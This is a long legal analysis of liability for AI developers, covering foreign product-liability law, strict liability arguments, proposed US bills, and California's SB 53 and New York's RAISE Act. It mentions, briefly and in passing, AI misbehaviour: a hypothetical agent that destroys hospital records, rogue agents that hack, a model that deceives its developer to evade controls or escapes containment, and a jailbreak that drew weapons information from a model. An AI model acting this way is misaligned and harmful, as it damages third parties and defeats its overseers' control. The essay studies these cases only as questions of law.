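Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive. Courts applying it consider how a company marketed its product, so a safety claim can raise the expected standard of safety here too. But the Act covers "goods" and may not cover software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review in 2025 that includes digital products and AI. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU rules anyway, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains, so a patient in Belfast may have a claim that a patient in London lacks.

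The hospitals would gain little from either set of rules, because the 1987 Act also excludes business property. In negligence, they would face the usual difficulty of proving causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had cut a patient's chance of survival from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance.

China makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but one court has declined to treat a chatbot as a product. In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and, when he challenged it, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that this promise did not bind the company and that the chatbot was a service, so the user had to prove carelessness. He lost, partly because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable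 steps to reduce them. On this approach, a Chinese developer's own broken promise would be at most evidence of carelessness, and the 30% figure would again apply to the hospitals.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. An earlier draft would have imposed strict liability for high-risk systems. The version the Senate passed leaves most cases to existing law but directs judges to reverse the burden of proof when the way an AI system works would make it excessively difficult for the victim to prove their case.

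That existing law is unusually strict about broken promises. Under Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990, any sufficiently precise public statement about a product or service binds the supplier and becomes part of the contract. A customer that qualifies as a consumer, as some businesses do, can ask a court to enforce the statement. A customer that learned of the missing week in time might therefore be able to demand the rest of the testing. The code also treats every victim of a defective product or service as a consumer and does not require them to prove carelessness. If a Brazilian court extended that protection to the hospitals, they could sue for their own losses without having signed a contract or read the promise.

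## Making developers pay regardless of care

Under product liability in both Europe and America, the victim still has to show that the product was defective. Full strict liability removes that requirement too. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and several proposed laws would extend it to AI.

### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which the House of Lords made a mill owner pay when his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American judges usually consult section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which lists six factors:

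- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

The last factor explains the doubts about AI that Ryan Calo expressed to Axios. A judge who thinks AI helps doctors and programmers will count that in the developers' favour.

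The newer *Restatement (Third)* leaves out social value. It requires only that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that the activity be uncommon. The commentary treats supplying electricity as common even where one company serves a whole town, because the wires reach everybody's home. AI models reach people in much the same way, so plaintiffs may struggle to show that training frontier models is uncommon, even though only a few companies do it.

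In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to make the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, however, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the possibility that negligence is an inadequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger.

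The hospital example offers evidence both for and against strict liability. Two full weeks of testing still leave a 14% chance of disaster, which suggests that care is not enough. But a $1 million safeguard that makes agents ask before they delete records would probably have prevented the disaster. The hospitals would cite that safeguard to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer to prove that care works and strict liability is unnecessary.

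Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened a farmer's mink into killing their kittens, and the Washington Supreme Court refused to apply the rule because the risk of such harm is not why people consider blasting dangerous. If a court classed frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because it might help someone build a biological weapon, the hospitals' lost records could fall outside the rule.

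### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI like blasting or keeping a tiger. He points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A plaintiff could quote that statement to show how serious the harm might be.

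Weil objects to negligence mainly because the victim has to identify an established precaution that the developer skipped and prove that it would have prevented the injury. Suppose OpenAI runs all the usual tests on a model, and someone gets around its safeguards and uses it for an enormous internet scam. Weil expects that OpenAI would escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

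Courts also tend to ask narrow questions about care. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large SUV. Weil thinks a court would similarly ask whether a developer ran the expected tests, and ignore whether it should have trained and released such a poorly understood model at all.

In the hospital example, a developer that finishes both weeks of testing still imposes an average loss of $56 million on the hospitals. If two weeks counts as reasonable care, the developer pays none of it. Negligence can therefore make the developer consider the $24 million that the second week would save, but the remaining $56 million, 70% of the original $80 million, has no effect on its decisions.

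That 70% affects the developer's decision to release the model. Suppose the developer expects to earn $50 million from the release and the second week of testing costs $5 million. Under negligence, it finishes the tests, releases the model and makes $45 million. Under strict liability, if it is sure to be sued and to pay, it expects to lose $11 million, so it delays the release until it can make the model safer. A court could in principle treat holding back a model as a precaution under the Hand formula. But it would have to weigh all the model's benefits to its users against all its risks, and Weil is probably right that few courts would try.

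Anthropic has proposed something in between. In a 2024 letter to California legislators, which Weil quotes, it suggested that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and this contributed to the harm. Weil replies that best practices may not be good enough. Anthropic itself had described AI safety as a young field in which researchers are still working out best practices.

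*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the decisions that matter happened inside a few companies' labs. The Washington Supreme Court gave a related reason for strict liability in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), where a gasoline trailer broke loose and a driver died in the fire. The court noted that such accidents often destroy the evidence of what caused them. The argument is weaker for AI, because a developer's test records normally survive the disaster and a court can order the developer to hand them over. For the hospitals, though, complete records would only confirm the 30% figure.

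### Four proposals

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that legal experts doubt current law is adequate. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that nobody might be legally responsible when an agent did something that would be criminal if a person did it. Four proposals from 2026 would change that.

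| Proposal | The developer is liable when | Is reasonable care a defence? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | its frontier model causes catastrophic harm | No | Model bill for states |
| CLAIM Act | its agent harms a third party | No | Discussion draft, House |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | its agent hacks a computer, it lacked reasonable safeguards, and it knew or should have known the agent could hack | Yes | Senate bill |
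| SAFE AI Act | its model takes an unintended action against a third party | Unsettled | Discussion draft, House |

### The catastrophic harm bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, published in July 2026, would impose strict liability. It classifies the development, training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to weigh the six factors to decide whether they are. No state has enacted it.

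Liability starts at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Below those thresholds, victims must rely on other laws. Deaths count together if one developer's models caused them within twelve months. A hundred suicides linked to one company's chatbots in a year might qualify, but each family would have to prove that the chatbots caused the other 99 deaths as well.

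The ten hospitals' loss of $400 million, or $40 million each, is too small to meet the property threshold. The agent would have to destroy the records of 26 such hospitals to reach it. The ten hospitals could still argue that losing their records had a "debilitating impact" on public health in their state, which would make them critical infrastructure. That argument would be easier to win in Vermont than in California.

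Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm could sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of when they discovered or should have discovered the injury. A state's attorney general could also seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill makes developers pay for catastrophes but doesn't forbid them to do anything, so it is unclear what would count as a violation.

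A developer could not use as a defense that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It could still argue that the model did not cause the harm, or that its own contribution was too remote. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then split the cost among themselves. Deployers, cloud providers, users and universities would be exempt from this liability unless they were frontier developers or belonged to the same corporate group as one. Victims could still sue them for negligence.

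### The bills in Congress

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) also appears to impose truly strict liability. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft focuses on AI agents, and the hospitals are the sort of third party that Wu says it would help.

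The Hawley-Murphy bill is often mentioned alongside it but rests on fault. The fullest account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to cover developers that knew or should have known their agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

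The existing law lets victims of hacking sue if they meet one of several conditions, the easiest being a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. It also counts the destruction of data as damage, so the hospitals would not have to argue over whether records are property. However, it bars suits over the negligent design of software, so the bill would need to change that provision to help the hospitals much. They would also have to show that the agent had hacked their systems rather than misused access they had given it.

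A developer's safety claims would matter a good deal under this bill. A promise that agents ask before deleting files would help show that such a safeguard was reasonable, and a system card describing a model's hacking skills would show that the developer knew about them.

Hawley and Murphy announced the bill on 1 October, the day after a Senate hearing on rogue agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) said Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill will lapse in January unless it passes before then.

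The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is mainly a regulatory bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs wants a system in which safety "never depends on a company's promise".

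The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Even a careful developer's model can do something unintended, so developers could be liable regardless of care, but this trigger alone does not settle whether care would be a defence. It also matters whose intention counts, because if a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and the model obeys, the criminal intended the attack even though the developer did not.

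### What happens to the promise

Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm it causes, so it has the same financial reason to finish the tests whether or not it promised any. The second week of testing costs the developer $5 million and, if the hospitals are certain to sue, win and collect, cuts its expected damages from $80 million to $56 million.

The rule can also make breaking a promise profitable. If the developer had promised a third week that cost $5 million and reduced expected damages by only $2.8 million, it would save $2.2 million on average by skipping that week. If the figures are right, this is not much of a concern, because the money would do more good elsewhere.

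But outsiders rarely have the figures. Customers and officials may rely on a developer's promise because they cannot judge the risk themselves. If the developer breaks the promise and no disaster follows, strict liability gives them no remedy. They would have to use the laws on warranty and deception, which the Institute's bill leaves in place. The bill's thresholds also limit how much it raises a developer's expected costs. If the ten hospitals did not count as critical infrastructure, the bill would add nothing to those costs, and skipping the second week would still save $5 million.

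### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to the "externalized benefits" of risky activity, his term for benefits to people who do not pay for them. If a model helps a scientist discover a drug, the patients benefit but pay the developer nothing. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes but receives only part of the value it creates.

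In the earlier release decision, the developer expected to earn $50 million, spend $5 million on the second week and pay $56 million in damages, so it held the model back. If the model would also have given the public $30 million in benefits that the developer could not charge for, releasing it would have left society $19 million better off, and strict liability would have prevented a worthwhile release. If those benefits were only $5 million, releasing the model would have left society $6 million worse off, and a negligence rule would have allowed that harmful release.

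Weil answers worries about innovation by arguing that if AI's benefits outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to carry on at about the same pace, even with higher prices. This does not fully answer Ramakrishnan, because some people benefit from AI without being customers, and the prices don't reflect their benefit. A better answer is that governments can subsidise public benefits directly, as Weil suggests for safety research. Letting the developer off its $56 million is also a subsidy, but the hospitals pay for it. However, a direct subsidy would need its own legislation, and the benefits it should cover are hard to measure.

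Some critics object to tort liability in general, not only to strict liability. Dean Ball warns in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that it could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt". Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the narrower concern that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for any harm a customer's agent causes may prefer to run the agent itself.

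### Misuse by other people

Strict liability could also make developers pay for other people's crimes. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that takes the opposite position, that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators that existing law "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI".

American case law gives some support to each side. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings. But in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to treat selling handguns as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger came from what buyers did with them. A developer that runs a model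 on its own servers looks more like the explosives companies, because it can watch for misuse and cut off a user, while one that lets people download the model looks more like the gun maker.

Weil instead argues that a manufacturer cannot make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards that block some harmful uses and allow legitimate ones. Liability gives developers a reason to improve those safeguards. The argument is weaker where a harmful use looks just like a legitimate one, as when a criminal and a security engineer ask a model to find the same software flaw.

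### Open release of model weights

The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot monitor the copies, repair them or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Strict liability would still allow these models, but a company that gives a model away has little revenue to cover the risk.

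Under a provision of the Institute's bill meant to limit the burden, a developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years. It is unclear whether this provision replaces the bill's general rule, which has no such limits, so a victim could try to sue under the general rule in the sixth year. The SAFE AI Act would create a similar burden if developers remained liable for the unintended actions of models that strangers had downloaded and altered.

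Whether strict liability would end open release depends on the risk. Suppose a company expects to gain $20 million in reputation and new business from publishing a model, and a catastrophe would cost it $2 billion. Under strict liability, publishing is unprofitable if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. Supporters of the rule would want the company not to publish in that case. But Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest here, because most of the benefit of a free model goes to people who never pay for it.

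The rule could also affect developers unequally. Weil acknowledges that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country. 葉's report notes that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If Moonshot has little property in the United States, an American strict liability law might stop American companies from publishing their models' weights while having almost no effect on Moonshot.

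## Writing the developer's own commitments into statute

California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can owe a penalty even if it causes no harm. Under strict liability, by contrast, a developer pays for the harm it causes regardless of what it promised.

The companies still write most of the content. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California therefore lets developers, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. Illinois has adopted a similar law.

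### What the two laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

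A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or the amount of testing. The company must review its framework every year and can change it at any time, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders took part in them.

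SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. These bans apply to interviews and blog posts as well as official documents, and the state does not have to find a customer or investor who believed the statement. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied would break the law but owe no penalty under SB 53 itself.

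The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these rules, including the definition of a large developer and the 30 days for publishing changes. The main differences are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Detail in the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
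| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek that penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office with power to make rules |

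New York's law was tougher before the governor negotiated changes to it. The maximum penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

### Enforcement so far

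In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity can benefit a company that writes its own rules.

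California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI makes no separate claim under SB 53.

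SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### The hospital example under SB 53

The duty to follow a framework covers the promise of two weeks' testing only if that promise is part of the framework, and these frameworks deal with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

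The hospitals' $400 million loss is below the threshold, but the definition concerns the danger the developer was managing, not the harm that happened. The promise qualifies if the outside testers were checking whether the agent could carry out cyberattacks on a huge scale, but probably doesn't if they were checking whether it made mistakes with customers' files.

Where the developer made the promise also matters. A developer with separate frameworks for legal compliance and voluntary commitments could put the promise of two weeks in the voluntary one and argue that it had no legal duty to keep it. The attorney general could reply that the two documents form a single framework. Either way, the developer could not lawfully claim to have finished tests for catastrophic risk if it had not.

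If the promise is in the legal framework, the maximum penalty for breaking it is $1 million. A developer that saved $5 million by breaking it would still come out $4 million ahead, even if it were certain to pay the penalty. When it releases the model, the developer also has to report how far outsiders took part in its assessments. An honest summary could give the attorney general evidence of the broken promise, and lying in the summary could cost another $1 million. The penalties would exceed the $5 million saving only if the court found at least six violations and imposed the maximum for each. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, though the state could cite the counting methods from the Johnson & Johnson case.

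From January the developer could face New York's penalties too. If each state punished it both for breaking the framework and for lying about it, the maximum would be $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. The New York figure assumes that the state's higher penalty applies to a second violation in the same case. The promise would have financial weight if the chance of paying the combined $6 million was above about 83%. With New York's original $10 million penalty for a first violation, a 50% chance would have been enough.

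SB 53 makes detection more likely by barring developers from punishing safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. But the developer might be able to avoid a violation by shortening the promise to one week, releasing the model, and publishing the change up to 30 days later. A court might hold that the old version applies until the new one is public, but the statute does not settle this. Anthropic's policy does not allow that delay.

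### Breach of statute as proof of negligence

The hospitals cannot collect these penalties, but they could use the violation in their own negligence suit. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute counts as a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury does not have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. California courts presume negligence from a violation, but the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

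The plaintiff must have suffered the kind of harm the legislature wanted to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The English court rejected the claim because the pens were meant to prevent disease. The developer would argue that SB 53 addresses billion-dollar disasters, and the hospitals would argue that theirs was the same kind of disaster on a smaller scale.

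A judge might also hesitate because the developer chose the two-week testing period and the legislature never decided that it was reasonable. Courts defer to safety statutes largely because elected legislators have already considered how much care is enough. The hospitals could reply that legislators deliberately made that period binding. If they lost this argument, they could still use the framework as ordinary evidence of what reasonable care required. SB 53's preamble would help them because it calls published frameworks "an industry best practice".

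Negligence per se proves carelessness but not causation, so a claim based on the missing week still fails because of the 30% figure. The doctrine would be more useful if the framework had promised that agents would ask before deleting records. The hospitals could then probably prove that leaving out that $1 million safeguard caused their loss. With expected damages of $80 million, the promise would have financial weight if the hospitals' chance of suing and winning was above 1.25%.

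Legislators can block this use of a statute. California's seat belt law provides that a violation does not establish negligence per se, and the state's consumer privacy law cannot serve as the basis for a private suit under any other law. SB 53 has no such clause. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties, but the act preserves people's rights and remedies under existing law. The RAISE Act preserves them too, but declares that it creates no private right of action "associated with violations" of its rules. Developers may argue that this declaration excludes negligence per se. It is more naturally read as excluding only suits brought under the act itself, because the right to sue for negligence already existed.

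### The duty of care that California rejected

In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set a standard that did not depend on what a company promised. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation that injured people or damaged property would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so the maximum for such a model would have been at least $10 million.

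Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated large models even in low-risk uses and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. SB 53 keeps the duty only as a remark in its preamble that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

### Congress and the states

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, but the president cannot do so alone. SB 53 expressly gives way if Congress preempts it. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. The department would have to persuade a court that the act conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. New York limited the act to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive a challenge.

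The FRONTIER Act began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill they introduced in July was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

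It kept the published frameworks and added licensed outside verifiers for the largest developers. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opted in could also seek this penalty. If the developer in the hospital example committed a new violation every day until it finished the tests, the maximum penalty would exceed its $5 million saving on the sixth day.

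Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It required outside evaluations, but the government could not set standards for the evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that companies would have faced few demands until Congress acted again. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security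 and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

A group of senators has discussed a duty of care instead. Rozen (2026) reported in September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that developers would have to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under such a duty, a broken promise would be evidence against a developer, and even a developer that had made no promises would have to justify its conduct.

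The senators' plan would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which was written before they had published the bill's text. *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (凤凰网, 2026) noted that Trump had called the government's existing powers sufficient, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would leave stronger state laws in force.

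If Congress overrode SB 53, the hospitals could no longer base a negligence per se claim on it. They might be able to use the federal statute instead, because state courts can treat a violation of federal law as negligence. An ordinary negligence claim would survive unless Congress overrode that too.

### When a company writes a weak rule

A developer that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise very little. If the developer in the hospital example had promised only "outside testing where appropriate", it might have skipped both weeks without breaking its framework. SB 53 wouldn't punish it for promising no testing at all, although the law does punish a company that promises two weeks and delivers one. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks whatever their frameworks contain.

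Legislators could require a minimum, such as two weeks of outside testing for every model. That would address the problem of the vague promise, but the right amount of testing varies. In the hospital example, a third week cost more than it was worth. A fixed number could also soon be out of date, and a regulator can revise its rules more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute. New York's new office has some power to do this, though the additional requirements mentioned in the act concern reporting and publication rather than testing.

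Outside audits would make it harder for a developer to break a promise secretly. If an audit raised the chance of a $1 million penalty from 10% to 90%, the expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $900,000. That is still far below the $5 million saving, so audits need to be combined with larger penalties. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework would also not object to a weak framework.

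The auditors need rules too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER's licensing system would make such competition harder. Audits may begin before any of these bills passes, because Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

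Requiring a regulator's approval before release addresses both weak promises and small penalties. If the regulator required two weeks of testing, a developer that stopped after one week could not release its model. By stopping early, it would risk the $50 million it expected to earn from the release rather than a $1 million penalty. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits.

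The case for requiring approval of each model before release is strong when a mistake could be catastrophic, but officials would need enough expertise to judge the tests, and delays would hold back safe models too. Officials could also use the power to punish a company they disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft partly to protect itself from a "capricious" executive branch. A regulator could instead approve each developer's framework and any changes to it, which would leave it with far fewer decisions to make. The developer could not then shorten the testing it had promised on the day of release without permission.

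## Deciding whether new liability reaches past conduct

A legislature that writes a new liability law has to decide whether the law covers models that developers have already released. The EU's new product rules do not apply to products that were on the market before the rules took effect. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would cover harm that happened before it passed.

### Statutes, rulings and time limits

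People use the word "retroactive" for three things. The most obvious is a statute that creates liability for conduct or harm that came before it.

A court ruling can have the same effect. When judges recognise a new duty, they normally apply it to the case in front of them, so the defendant learns about the duty after breaking it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. The ruling let a student's parents sue over her 1969 murder, which happened before any court in the state had announced such a duty. If a court adopted Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care, or agreed with Weil that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, the developer in that case would probably have to pay under a rule that did not exist when it released its model.

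A long time limit for suing is not really retroactive, because the law was already in force when the company acted. But a developer sued in 2040 over a model from 2027 may have complaints similar to those about retroactive laws, since witnesses will have left and the jury will be used to much better safety testing.

### Section 501 of the AI LEAD Act

Under section 501 of the U.S. Congress bill, the act would apply to any suit begun on or after the day it became law, "without regard to whether the harm" or the conduct behind it came earlier. Congress could have chosen a narrower rule:

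| The law covers | Release and harm both before it | Release before, harm after | Release and harm both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases after it passes | No | No | Yes |
| Harm after it passes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suits begun after it passes (section 501) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Section 303 gives victims four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This period does not run for children until they turn 18, so someone harmed at 12 could sue until 22. It also pauses while a suit against the developer or a deployer is pending. Unlike the EU's directive, the bill has no final cut-off, so a victim who could not have discovered the cause for 20 years could still sue.

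Together the two sections could help people who have run out of time under state law. California families normally have two years to sue over a death. If a family learned in 2025 that a chatbot had contributed to a relative's death and did not sue, its state claim would expire in 2027, but the bill would let it bring a federal claim until 2029. In *Chase Securities Corp. v. Donaldson* (1945), the Supreme Court even let legislatures revive expired claims.

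### What the Constitution allows

Barnes & Thornburg warned that applying the bill retroactively could raise due process and fairness concerns. The Constitution bans ex post facto laws, which punish people for something that was legal when they did it. But since 1798 the Supreme Court has applied that ban only to criminal law, so developers would have to rely on vaguer protections.

The first is a presumption that Congress does not mean a statute to attach new legal consequences to past events unless it clearly says so. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had left her job at a Texas factory after a colleague sexually harassed her, and the law at the time gave her no damages. Congress created a right to damages in 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the Court refused to apply the new right to her case. An earlier version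 of the law had contained an explicit retroactivity clause, but the president vetoed it, partly because of its "unfair retroactivity rules".

Section 501 is the kind of clause that was missing in *Landgraf*, so the presumption against retroactivity would not help developers. The Court also described the constitutional obstacles to retroactive civil laws as "now modest", but it thought punitive damages for past conduct would raise a serious constitutional question. The AI LEAD Act's civil penalties could raise the same question, because they are also a form of punishment.

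Retroactive liability is easier to defend as compensation. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners disabled by black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The Court considered this a rational way to spread the cost to those who had profited from the miners' work, but said it would "hesitate to approve" retroactive liability on a theory of deterrence or blame. Sponsors of an AI bill should therefore argue that a company should bear the costs of its own business, and be careful about arguing that retroactive liability gives developers a reason to behave well.

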